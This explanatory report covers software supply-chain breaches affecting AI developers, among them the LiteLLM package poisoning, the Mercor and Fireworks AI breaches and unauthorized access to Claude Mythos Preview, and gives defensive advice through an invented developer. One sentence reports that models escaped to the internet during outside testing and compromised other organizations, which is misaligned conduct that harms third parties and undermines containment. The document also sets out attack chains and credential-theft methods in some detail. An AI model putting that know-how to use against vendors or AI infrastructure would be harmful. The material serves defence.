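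**Sending fewer fields** limits the damage even when a vendor is careless. BORN Ontario's stolen files contained no bank or card details, social insurance numbers, email addresses, passwords, or the version codes that accompany Ontario health card numbers. Leaving these out ruled out some kinds of fraud, even though every other safeguard on the registry's server had failed. In Nova Scotia, Cl0p took financial information and social insurance numbers from the province's server, and the province had to offer credit monitoring to those affected.

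Withholding a field also protects it from breaches at a vendor's own vendors. If an employer never sends a field to its pension company, the pension company can't forward it to PBI, whether or not the employer knows that PBI exists.

But including fewer fields may not reduce the number of victims. The registry's files still had names, addresses, dates of birth, test results and the outcomes of pregnancies, and exposing these could hurt people even if no one used them for fraud. The registry had replaced some entries, such as mental health diagnoses, with arbitrary codes. This helps only if thieves can't get the list that explains the codes, and that list may not stay secret if many hospitals and clinics use it. Some vendors also need sensitive data to do their work. A pension company has to identify the people it pays, so it will hold names and identity numbers no matter how much other data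 its customers leave out.

**Encrypting files before upload** differs from the encryption that MOVEit already provided, which protects files if someone steals the disk. BORN Ontario's server encrypted all its files with a strong standard method, but it had access to the keys because it had to open files for legitimate users. Cl0p made the software decrypt the files.

If the sender encrypts a file so that only the recipient's separate system can decrypt it, the transfer server holds only unreadable data. Cl0p could have copied that data and learned little more than file names, sizes and who was sending to whom. Encryption of this kind would have protected even the recent, complete files that a deletion rule leaves on the server. This conclusion is inferred from how the theft worked, not from a known case in which such encryption protected an organization's files.

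Encryption before upload has a limit in the cases above, because the recipient must decrypt the file to use it and may then put a readable copy on its own transfer server. A university could encrypt everything it sends to TIAA and still lose the data when TIAA passes records to PBI, unless TIAA encrypts them again. Encryption also fails if the recipient stores its key on the transfer server, perhaps so that incoming files open automatically.

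BORN Ontario went further for one group of recipients. It now keeps all analytical work inside its own systems, so it no longer needs to send them files. Where a vendor can work this way, the organization avoids the problem of copies, but the vendor needs a login, which creates a different risk.

### Cl0p's campaigns up to 2026

Cl0p had used much the same method before MOVEit. In 2020 and 2021 it exploited previously unknown flaws in Accellion's file-transfer devices. In early 2023 it attacked GoAnywhere, Fortra's file-transfer product, and claimed about 130 victims in ten days. The FBI and CISA report no sign that the attackers moved from GoAnywhere into victims' wider networks, so they apparently needed only the files on the server. In December 2024 the group again targeted file-transfer software, exploiting flaws in Cleo's products.

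Cl0p then turned to software that businesses use to run their operations. Kapko (2026), in *The long tail of Clop's PTC hack is just beginning to emerge*, reports that Cl0p began attacking users of Oracle E-Business Suite, which handles work such as finance and purchasing, in the summer of 2025. It attacked dozens of organizations over more than three months before sending extortion emails.

In 2026 Cl0p targeted Windchill and FlexPLM, two PTC products that manufacturers and retailers use to manage product designs and supply chains. The group probably began exploiting a flaw in them in early June. PTC disclosed the flaw on June 17 and issued a patch the next day, and the extortion emails began in mid-July. *Cl0p Hacking Group Claims Data Theft From Shell, Philips, GE and Fiserv* (Ncube, 2026) puts the number of companies Cl0p named at nearly 50 by mid-August. *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names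 Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026) gives more than 40 a few days later. Both counts are based on the group's own claims. Two of the companies, Toast and Zebra, confirmed intrusions to Kapko but described the effects as limited.

Most of MOVEit's 2,773 victims were indirect, and many came forward months later, so the dozens counted here do not show that Cl0p has become less dangerous. In July 2023 Callow knew of only about 270 MOVEit victims. The roughly 400 organizations that Cl0p had reached directly by that September are a fairer comparison. The later campaigns still look smaller, perhaps because a company's purchasing or design system holds fewer records belonging to other organizations than a transfer server does.

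Cl0p's basic method is nearly the same, but two changes make it harder to limit what the group takes. One is that a business application needs its data permanently. A company can't delete a current design or an unpaid invoice after 14 days, and the application can't work with files it can't read. Deletion after transfer and encryption before upload were plausible defenses against the MOVEit thefts, but they do little to protect the live data in Oracle's or PTC's products. Removing old records and unnecessary fields still helps.

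The other is that Cl0p can do more once it is inside. According to a report by the security company ReliaQuest, cited by Kapko, the group's tools for Windchill decrypt stored credentials and help attackers move through the victim's network, while imitating the software's normal functions. A longer stay also makes deletion less effective, because an intruder who watches a system for three months will see every monthly file, even if each one is deleted after two days.

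PTC patched the systems that it hosts for customers and urged everyone else to patch their own. Hosting with the supplier removes the delay between a patch's release and its installation, but it would not have helped anyone attacked in early June. Patching also continued long after the first fix, as PTC (2026) announced two more serious flaws in August and a patch for another critical one on November 11. MOVEit's customers also had to keep patching in 2023, when Progress disclosed further flaws on June 9, June 15 and July 6.

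Organizations whose data Cl0p took years ago may still face new demands. On September 18, 2026, a rival group, ShinyHunters, defaced Cl0p's website. According to Palmer (2026), in *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*, ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen private keys and server data and said it would extort Cl0p. The two groups had been feuding since 2025 over who owned the Oracle flaw, which both had used. Kobie (2026), in *'Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit'*, reports that experts warned earlier victims could suffer if data leaks from Cl0p. Victims who paid Cl0p for a promise to delete their data are also at risk if it kept a copy.

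## Listing what an AI developer's vendors hold and can reach

Many organizations that lost data through MOVEit didn't know the server existed, so they couldn't have asked anyone to delete the data sooner. An AI developer can avoid this problem by listing its vendors and what each one has. The work is tedious but needs no special software, and the developer needs the list before it can sensibly limit a vendor's data or credentials.

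### Five entries and one question

For each vendor, someone at the developer writes down:

1. the data the vendor holds, including old copies, and whose data it is
2. the credentials it holds, such as API keys, OAuth grants and logins
3. the systems it can enter with them
4. the software it supplies, and where that software runs
5. the vendors it relies on, as far as the developer can find out

Then they ask what an attacker with full control of that vendor could take or reach today. The contract describes only what the vendor is supposed to have, so someone has to open the shared folders, list the keys that still work, and log in with the vendor's account to see what it can reach.

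Payment records are a good place to find vendors, but they don't include anything free. The developer also needs lists of the OAuth grants in its office software and code-hosting accounts, the keys it has issued, and the packages its programs install.

Fernhill, an invented developer, sells access to one language model and is training the next. A real company would have dozens of vendors, but six are enough to show the method.

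| Vendor | Data it holds | Credentials it holds | Systems it can enter | Software it supplies | Vendors it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling firm | Two years of training tasks, grading instructions and finished examples | Logins to Fernhill's chat workspace | Chat workspace, project folders | None | Chat service, video-interview tool, open-source packages |
| Evaluation firm | Test results, release plans | API key for the unreleased model | Test server for that model | Test scripts | Cloud host |
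| Analytics service | Customers' names, email addresses, locations and account IDs | None | None | Script on the pages where customers manage their API keys | Cloud host |
| Customer support tool | Tickets and attached files | OAuth grant for the customer database | Customer database | Chat window on the help pages | AI company that summarizes tickets |
| Open-source model gateway | None | None | None | The gateway, which stores keys for four AI providers | Tools that build and check each release |
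| Outside inference provider | Weights of the released model, 30 days of customers' prompts | Key that reads the released model's storage folder | That folder | Small connecting library | Data center operator |

The gateway's developers hold none of Fernhill's data, have no login, and receive no money from Fernhill. The risk comes from their program, which runs on Fernhill's server. A form that covered only the vendor as a company would omit the program and make the developers look harmless.

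### Small services with customer data

Fernhill's analytics service records how customers move around its website. OpenAI used Mixpanel to do the same on the site where developers manage their API use. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the dataset on November 25, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

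According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data exposed in the breach may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs. The attacker got no passwords, API keys, payment details or chats, so OpenAI told customers they didn't need to replace their keys. It warned them to expect phishing, since an email that quotes someone's real account ID is more convincing.

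A developer that already has a list of the fields it sends to a vendor can estimate what was taken as soon as the vendor reports a breach, without waiting for a copy of the stolen file. The list should also include whose data it is. OpenAI first described the people affected as API users, then added in December that they included some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-center tickets. It had notified those people from the start and had only left them out of the public description. Few people would guess that an analytics tool for the API site held details of someone who had asked for help with ChatGPT.

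Mixpanel's attacker exported stored data, but someone with full control of Fernhill's analytics service might do more. If Fernhill's pages load the script directly from the vendor's servers, the attacker can change it to copy whatever appears on the page, including a new API key at the moment a customer creates it. The question assumes full control because of risks like this, and because a past breach shows only the least an attacker could have taken from such a vendor.

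An attacker could get more from the support tool. The Okta breach showed that customers attach files containing live session tokens. Fernhill's tool also has an OAuth grant that lets support agents see who is writing to them, and an attacker could use it to read the records of every customer, including those who have never asked for help.

### A free program with everyone's keys

A model gateway passes requests from a company's applications to several AI models, adding the right provider's key to each request. This keeps the keys out of the applications but puts them all in the gateway. Attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, in 2026.

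The March attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated system that builds and publishes its releases. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in that system. It did not restrict Trivy to a fixed, known version. It ran Trivy in the same environment as the steps that published releases. That environment also held long-lived publishing credentials, which any step could read. When attackers compromised Trivy, they therefore obtained the credentials to publish as LiteLLM.

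On March 24 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python packages. The code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. Snyk also puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. At an even rate, that would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 420,000 in three hours, though many projects are set to install a fixed older version and would not have been affected.

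The risk to companies that used LiteLLM therefore depended on how they had installed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists two groups that may have been affected: people who installed the package that day without specifying a version, and people who hadn't chosen LiteLLM but used another package that installed it. Customers who ran the official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified an exact version of each component.

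That answer was no longer safe in October, when the second attack also put malware into the Docker images, including those labeled "latest" and "main-stable". A customer who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe both times, at least until the next planned upgrade. Fernhill's entry for the gateway should therefore record the exact version in use and what would cause it to change.

The October malware also shows how much a gateway can expose. Drawing on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware took the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. It also took cloud credentials and passwords saved in browsers. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. On a cloud server, it also requested the credentials for the server's role, which is the set of permissions the cloud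 provider gives to whatever runs there.

Fernhill's staff would have to look that role up. Suppose the engineer who set up the gateway reused a role from another project, and it can read the storage where Fernhill keeps its training data and the weights of its unreleased model. An attacker who poisons the gateway can then copy those files, even though nobody intended the gateway to reach them. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who ran the March versions to assume that the attackers have every credential available to LiteLLM. A developer can list those credentials before an attack and reduce their number.

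### A labelling firm with its customers' training plans

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In early April 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Researchers thought that TeamPCP, the group that had poisoned LiteLLM in March, had begun working with Lapsus$. Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. The obvious explanation is that one group collected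 Mercor's credentials and the other used them, but Mercor did not answer questions about this.

What the thieves learned about AI companies' training projects is less certain. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports that they may have taken customers' datasets and information about secret projects. The security company Halborn says the stolen material included records of how OpenAI chooses training data, how Meta builds its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and how Anthropic applies safety labels. Halborn gives no source, so its claim is best treated as an allegation.

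A developer can fill in its own table without settling the matter. A labelling firm needs instructions to do its work, and those instructions reveal what the customer wants its model to learn and how it judges a good answer. Anyone who controls the firm can read them, along with the personal records of the people who do the labelling. Halborn mentions passport scans and Social Security numbers, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Fernhill may never have seen those documents, but some of the people they identify worked on its projects, and a thief could use the records to find and approach them.

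TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports, citing WIRED, that Meta paused its work with Mercor. According to Benzinga, OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and said that its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic also investigated. A pause keeps new material away from a vendor that may still have an intruder in its systems, but it doesn't protect material already taken. To investigate, OpenAI had to establish which of its datasets Mercor had, and a current inventory would provide that list on the first day.

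An inventory probably would not have warned Mercor's customers about Trivy. A customer can ask a vendor which other companies handle the customer's data, but LiteLLM was a free package that Mercor ran, so the answer might well have left it out. Even a full list of the packages in Mercor's software would probably have omitted Trivy, because LiteLLM's developers used the scanner to check their releases and did not ship it with the package. The entry for a vendor's own vendors will never be complete, but it is worth filling in because it can show that three vendors all depend on the same host.

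The question about full control is still useful when that entry is wrong, because an attacker would have found the same files at Mercor whether they got in through a scanner, a phishing email or a dishonest employee.

### A contractor's way into an unreleased model

An evaluation firm has to use a model before its release, so Fernhill gives it a key. The nearest real case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and limited to a small number of companies because it could find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had viewed.

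Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment, according to The Next Web.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly learned about Anthropic's past practices from the data stolen from Mercor and used that knowledge to guess the model's online location. It used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group seems to have acted out of curiosity, but criminals with the same access could have used the model to look for flaws to exploit, or sold the access.

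Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* presents all this as one chain, in which the breach at LiteLLM caused the breach at Mercor, which caused the one at Anthropic. The evidence gets weaker along the chain. LiteLLM has described how the attackers used Trivy, and Mercor has confirmed the link to LiteLLM, but the connection between Mercor and Mythos Preview depends on Bloomberg's reporting. Even if that reporting is right, the last link is looser than the others, because the Mercor data only helped the group find the model and they needed the contractor's access to use it.

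The secrecy of the address should not have mattered, because people can guess an address. A system that is safe only while its address stays secret has no working login check. If the reports are accurate, either the contractor's credentials were meant to cover Mythos Preview or nothing checked them against a list of permitted models. An inventory entry that lists only "model access" would not distinguish between these cases. Fernhill's entry should name each model that the evaluation firm's key opens, and someone should test the entry by using the key to request a model that the firm has no reason to use.

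### Ranking the six

A vendor's price is a poor guide to exposure, as the table below shows. The contract values in the table, like the company, are invented. Companies often review their most expensive vendors most closely, which makes some sense because a large contract usually means a lot of shared work and more influence over the vendor.

| Exposure | Vendor | Yearly contract | What an attacker could take today | Real case |
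|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model gateway | $0 | Training data, unreleased weights and four AI providers' keys | LiteLLM, 2026 |
| 2 | Inference provider | $9 million | Weights of the released model, 30 days of prompts | Northflank, 2026 |
| 3 | Data-labelling firm | $6 million | Training tasks and instructions, workers' identity documents | Mercor, 2026 |
| 4 | Customer support tool | $60,000 | The customer database, plus tokens in attached files | Okta, 2023 |
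| 5 | Evaluation firm | $400,000 | Use of the unreleased model, test results, release plans | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| 6 | Analytics service | $30,000 | Contact details, plus API keys that customers create during the attack | Mixpanel, 2025 |

The order depends mainly on whether Fernhill could undo the loss. It can replace a stolen key in minutes and dispute the bill, but it can't get back copied weights or training methods, and the people in a stolen database can't easily change their names and addresses. The gateway comes first because its server's role gives access to files whose theft Fernhill could never undo. The inference provider holds only the released model, but a thief who copies the weights can run that model forever. The Northflank breach is an imperfect match, since customers lost stored secrets and nobody has reported a theft of weights there. Fireworks, which runs AI models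 for other companies, has also had a breach.

The order in the middle of the table is a matter of judgment. Fernhill puts the evaluation firm fifth because it can cancel the firm's key. But if Fernhill's unreleased model were as good at breaking into computers as Mythos Preview, criminals who used it for a few days could do lasting harm to other people, and the firm would belong near the top.

This ranking leaves out how likely each breach is, because customers are bad at judging the odds. Okta sold login security and IBM sold security services, and both lost customers' data. A developer can see its exposure and often change it the same day, but it can only guess at the likelihood of a breach. The drawback is that a developer may worry most about a breach that will probably never happen, such as one at a large inference provider with a hundred security staff, and less about a small open-source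 project with one or none. A guess about likelihood is still useful for choosing between vendors with similar exposure, and two successful attacks in seven months would count against LiteLLM.

The ranking also shows where a small change would help most. Without paying anything or changing vendors, Fernhill can give the gateway a new role that can't read the storage. An attacker who poisons the program would then get four replaceable keys and whatever prompts pass through, and the gateway would drop from first place to about fourth.

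### How the list goes wrong

A vendor list can look complete but omit the vendor that attackers use. The missing entries are usually tools adopted by a single employee, because these often cost nothing and need no approval. An engineer types one command to install a package, or clicks "allow" to connect a note-taking service to a work calendar. A vendor can also end up holding a credential without anyone deciding to share it. At Okta, an employee's personal Google account ended up holding the password of a service account, which in effect made Google's password storage an unlisted vendor. The lists of grants and packages would show the note-taking service and the package, but not a password saved in a personal account, which the developer has to prevent on the laptop itself.

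Forgotten integrations are harder to find, as the October attack on LiteLLM shows. The company had an experimental tool, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which needed a GitHub credential so that AI agents could propose changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that someone had given the tool a token from the organization owner's account without narrowing the token's scope. The tool therefore had full control of all the company's code.

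On May 27, 2026, a configuration file containing the tool's master key went into a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take the owner's token. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and used the three identities to change the release process and publish the malware. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker searched other internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

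After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the stages of its release system and began moving to publishing credentials that expire quickly. It later acknowledged that this hardening did not prevent the October attack. Much of the work concerned the route that the first attackers had used, but the second attacker came in through a side project. An inventory of the owner account's live tokens and their purposes might have found that project, because one of the tokens was in an experimental tool. An inventory made in March would have missed the key that leaked in May, so someone has to repeat the inventory, at least whenever a new tool receives a powerful credential.

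Shared contractor accounts cause a different kind of error, because the list includes the account but understates how many people use it. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, a member of its faculty, who blamed the incident on a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials. Anthropic's published statements do not mention shared credentials, so that detail is reported but not confirmed by the company. The problem is common, though. Suppose Fernhill gives its evaluation firm one login and eight people use it. The inventory shows one account, and the access log records everything the eight people do under one user. When one of them leaves, the password still works for that person until someone changes it and gives the new one to the other seven. If Fernhill sees suspicious activity on the account, it can't tell who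 was responsible and can only stop it by shutting out the whole firm.

Fernhill can avoid this by giving each person an account and asking the firm for a monthly list of who still works on the project. This takes some effort on both sides, and firms with high staff turnover may resist it. These measures would not have stopped a contractor's employee from misusing their own account, which may be what happened with Mythos Preview, but they would have made that person easier to identify and cut off.

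Finally, a developer's list has one line for each vendor and leaves out the vendor's other customers. Mercor worked for at least three competing AI companies, so one theft could expose the plans of all three. This makes such a vendor a better target than any one customer's contract would suggest. A mistake at a shared vendor can also affect several customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got onto the internet that year and compromised outside organizations during tests with one evaluation firm, Irregular. The labs attributed this to a misconfiguration, and no criminal was involved. Fernhill can ask its labelling firm which competitors it serves and whether their files share a database or administrators with Fernhill's. The firm may refuse to name its customers, but it should be able to answer the second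 question.

Listing each vendor on a separate line also hides how one vendor's data can help an attacker at another. If Bloomberg's account is right, what Mercor knew about Anthropic's naming habits became useful only when combined with a contractor's login somewhere else. In Fernhill's case, the labelling firm's chat logs might contain the address of the test server that the evaluation firm's key opens. Checking every pair of vendors would take too long for a company with dozens of them. It can more quickly search the shared chats and folders for keys, server addresses and the code names of unreleased models, and remove what the vendor doesn't need.

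## Deciding what data a vendor may hold, and for how long

A developer that has listed its vendors can see what it would lose if each one were breached. It can reduce that loss by letting vendors hold less data for less time. The October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI gives some idea of how much this helps, because at least three customers lost data and each had given the vendor different data.

### Two entries at Fireworks

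Fireworks runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Many use it to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so they don't have to manage the expensive machines themselves.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that the intruder had reached the environment variables of some customers' evaluation jobs (automated tests of a model's performance), where customers had stored API keys and tokens. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to datasets or models. Braintrust, another company whose software tests AI models, had a similar breach. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust warned every customer that had stored AI providers' keys with it after three of them saw suspicious jumps in usage.

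The second breach came through a vendor's vendor. On October 23, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they used that access the next day to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

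On November 9, Fireworks announced that attackers had also reached a few customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Claims Journal ties this access to the early October intrusion, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) ties it to the second one.

Fireworks blames a financially motivated group for at least the first entry and describes the breaches as part of a wave of LLMjacking. Greig cites Google's investigators, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day at some victims.

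Fireworks reported losing only stored material. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that some of the company's services keep no prompts or outputs by default, and that it found no evidence that the attackers had read that traffic. After the breach, Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service dataset uploads and downloads but kept offering a training service that doesn't store datasets.

### What Cursor, Uber and Notion had handed over

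Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a cloud storage bucket. The bucket held traces, which record what a coding agent read, wrote and ran during a session. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. The key was read-only, so Fireworks could copy the traces but not change them.

That restriction didn't help, because the attacker only needed to read. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the steps that followed:

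1. The attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and copied traces from the bucket.
2. A few traces contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor used.
3. Those tools held archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen credential to plant tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programming with Claude. The copies went onto the server from which Cursor's users download extensions.

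Up to 5,000 users may have received the malware in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it. Cursor warned them that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

The stolen traces were old and came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in them. But the traces also contained a way into Cursor's own tools. Cursor does not explain how it got there, though the traces may have included its engineers' sessions.

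Uber lost far more personal data, but the intrusion went no further. Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks containing images of driver's licences and text extracted from them. On October 7, someone used the vendor's credentials to read this data, and Uber's monitoring raised no alarm. HotHardware's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that 149,346 people were affected and that the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

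The credentials did not open any of Uber's other systems, according to *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026). That limit probably spared Uber much further harm, but it did not protect the drivers' data. Uber had found no misuse of the data by November 10, the date of the notice described in *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Sriram, 2026).

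Fireworks held two kinds of data for Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small dataset. It contained only synthetic test data, so Notion had no customers to notify. Six days later, Fireworks confirmed that they had also accessed a second dataset, which contained transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Notion (2026) says that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and that for the vast majority of those, the transcripts did not identify the author or the workspace with a label.

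| Customer | Data within the attackers' reach | Where it was | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Old coding-agent traces, a few with credentials | Cursor's bucket, which Fireworks could read | Intrusion into Cursor's tools, then malware offered to up to 5,000 users |
| Uber | Licence images and extracted text | Uber's cloud storage, which Fireworks could read | 149,346 people exposed |
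| Notion | Synthetic test data | Fireworks | None for customers |
| Notion | Chat transcripts, mostly without labels | Fireworks | Customers had to check chats for sensitive data and replace any credentials in them |

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. The comparison holds either way, because in each case the attackers got what the customer had let the vendor access.

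### Sending less, and sending made-up data

Fernhill, the invented developer, can ask which parts of each dataset on its vendor list the vendor needs for its task. A firm that sorts support tickets by topic needs the text of each ticket but not the customer's email address. A firm that tests a new model may need only 5,000 conversations, but Fernhill might have given it the whole archive because that was easier than picking a sample.

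Some tasks need sensitive data. The extracted text in Uber's storage suggests that a model had been reading the licences, which it can't do without an image of them. But the model may not need the whole image. If it only has to find the expiry date, software can black out the photograph and address first. Once the model has read the licence, the image can usually be deleted.

Made-up data is enough for many tasks, such as checking that files load, that two systems can exchange them, and that the vendor's service is fast enough. Notion's test dataset was the clearest success in the episode, because attackers took it and no customer was harmed. Fernhill should generate such data from a description of the fields, because engineers in a hurry sometimes copy real records and change only the names, which leaves real addresses, account numbers and keys in the file.

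Data kept in a customer's own storage is still exposed if a vendor can read it. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* describes an option in which the dataset stays in the customer's bucket and Fireworks reads it there without saving a copy. Cursor and Uber had roughly this kind of arrangement, and attackers used access meant for the vendor to copy their data. The advantage of this option is that the customer can delete the files or close off access without waiting for the vendor.

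Fireworks also offers a training service where the customer sends data in small batches, already converted into the numerical units that a model processes. Fireworks doesn't keep the batches as a dataset after using them, so an attacker who breaks in after the job has finished will find no training file. However, anyone who controls the machines during the job could still read the batches as they arrive.

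### Removing identifiers and secrets when the data is recorded

Because the labels had been removed from Notion's stolen transcripts, the thief couldn't simply look up what a particular company had been discussing. Notion could still work out which customers to contact and let them review their own chats, presumably by comparing the transcripts with its own records.

But the text of a chat can identify its author even without a label, and it can contain a password. Notion told affected customers to treat the chats as exposed and to replace any credentials they had pasted into them. Leaving out tool call results (data that an AI fetches from other programs while answering) probably prevented a worse loss, because those results can include whole documents that the user never typed into the chat.

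Secrets are an even bigger problem in coding data. An agent fixing a program may open the program's configuration file or print its settings, and the trace then includes any keys they contain, perhaps without the user ever noticing.

Software can find many of these keys before anyone saves the trace. Some providers start every key with the same few characters, so a scanner can search for that pattern. It can also flag long random-looking strings, or compare the text with a protected list of the company's own secrets. A password written as ordinary words is much harder to catch. The scanner replaces each match with a placeholder such as "API_KEY_1", and uses the same placeholder each time that key appears, so a model can still learn how the program uses the key.

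It is best to redact secrets when a trace is recorded, because copies spread. A trace saved with a live key in it may end up in a backup, an analyst's folder and a vendor's bucket, and anyone who wants to clean it later has to find every copy. At Cursor, the attacker also found credentials in the customer support data, a separate collection that a scan of the traces alone would have missed. Cursor has since extended its scanning to its code repositories and other internal data. The drawback of redacting early is that if the scanner removes a harmless string that an engineer needs to diagnose a fault, nobody can get it back.

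Redaction can also fail without anyone noticing. LangSmith, a service that records what AI applications do, lets developers hide a model's outputs from its records. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw in which this setting didn't apply to streamed output, which appears on the screen piece by piece. A developer who had turned on the setting could have believed that every output was hidden while LangSmith's software recorded the streamed ones in full.

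Fernhill can look for such gaps by planting a fake key in a typed message, a streamed answer, an attached file and an error report, and then searching the stored records for it. It should repeat the test after software updates.

When a scanner finds a real key in old records, Fernhill should also revoke it. LiteLLM's staff removed a leaked key from a public repository but failed to revoke it.

### Setting deletion dates

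A vendor's promise to keep no data may cover only some of its services. Fireworks AI calls its policy "zero data retention", but what it keeps depends on how a customer uses its services. The table draws on the company's description of its training services, its *Zero data retention*, and its chief executive's remarks about batch jobs, in which a customer uploads a file of many requests to process together.

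| Use of Fireworks | What Fireworks keeps | When it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests to open models | No prompts or answers in permanent storage | Within minutes, from temporary memory |
| Responses API, with default settings | Whole conversations | Within 30 days, often sooner |
| Batch jobs | Uploaded files | When the customer deletes them |
| Training on an uploaded dataset | The dataset | When the customer deletes it |
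| Any training | Logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) | After 30 days, or earlier on request |

The datasets and batch files are likely to be the most sensitive items in the table, and they are also the ones that stay until somebody remembers to delete them. Fernhill should therefore set a deletion date when it uploads a file, and name a person or schedule a program to delete it. A training dataset could be deleted the day after the job finishes. Checkpoints may need longer, because engineers use them to restart a failed job.

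Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping its data, and Notion thought it had no stored files to delete. According to KIberblick, Notion's investigation found that Fireworks had kept data from the services Notion used. Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, partly explains this in Mercer's *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), saying that batch processing relies on stored files and that customers must remove them. Fireworks has a setting that blocks such storage across a whole account, but it is off by default, and turning it on doesn't erase existing files.

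Notion says it used Fireworks for "classification jobs" that helped customers understand how they used AI. If these were batch jobs, Notion had a promise that its data wouldn't be stored but was using a service that had to store data to work. A customer could easily have missed the conflict, because a version of Fireworks' *Secure Training* from before the breach mentions the exception for the Responses API but not the one for batch jobs.

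Early deletion could have limited what the second intrusion exposed in October. Fireworks published its first notice on October 9, and the second intrusion came 15 days later. The intruders could not have reached any file that a customer had deleted in between, as long as no copy was left behind. Notion deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4, two days after Fireworks first contacted it. That protected the data from later intruders, but not from those who had already copied it.

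### Checking that the data is gone

Fernhill can test a vendor's deletion with the same kind of planted record it uses to test redaction. It sends a made-up conversation containing a unique phrase through each of the vendor's services it uses. After the deletion date, someone lists the files in Fernhill's account, tries to download the conversation, and asks the vendor's staff to search for the phrase. If a service is supposed to keep nothing, they can check the next day. If Notion's chats were in batch files visible in its own account, a check like this would have found them.

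The test can't rule out copies that a customer can't see, such as backups or files an engineer moved to another machine. The second entry at Fireworks began on development machines and still led to customers' data. According to Notion's timeline, Fireworks gave Notion the affected dataset to analyse four days after Notion had deleted all its data from the Fireworks system. Investigators may have had good reason to keep that copy as evidence, but it means that an empty account doesn't prove the vendor has no data left.

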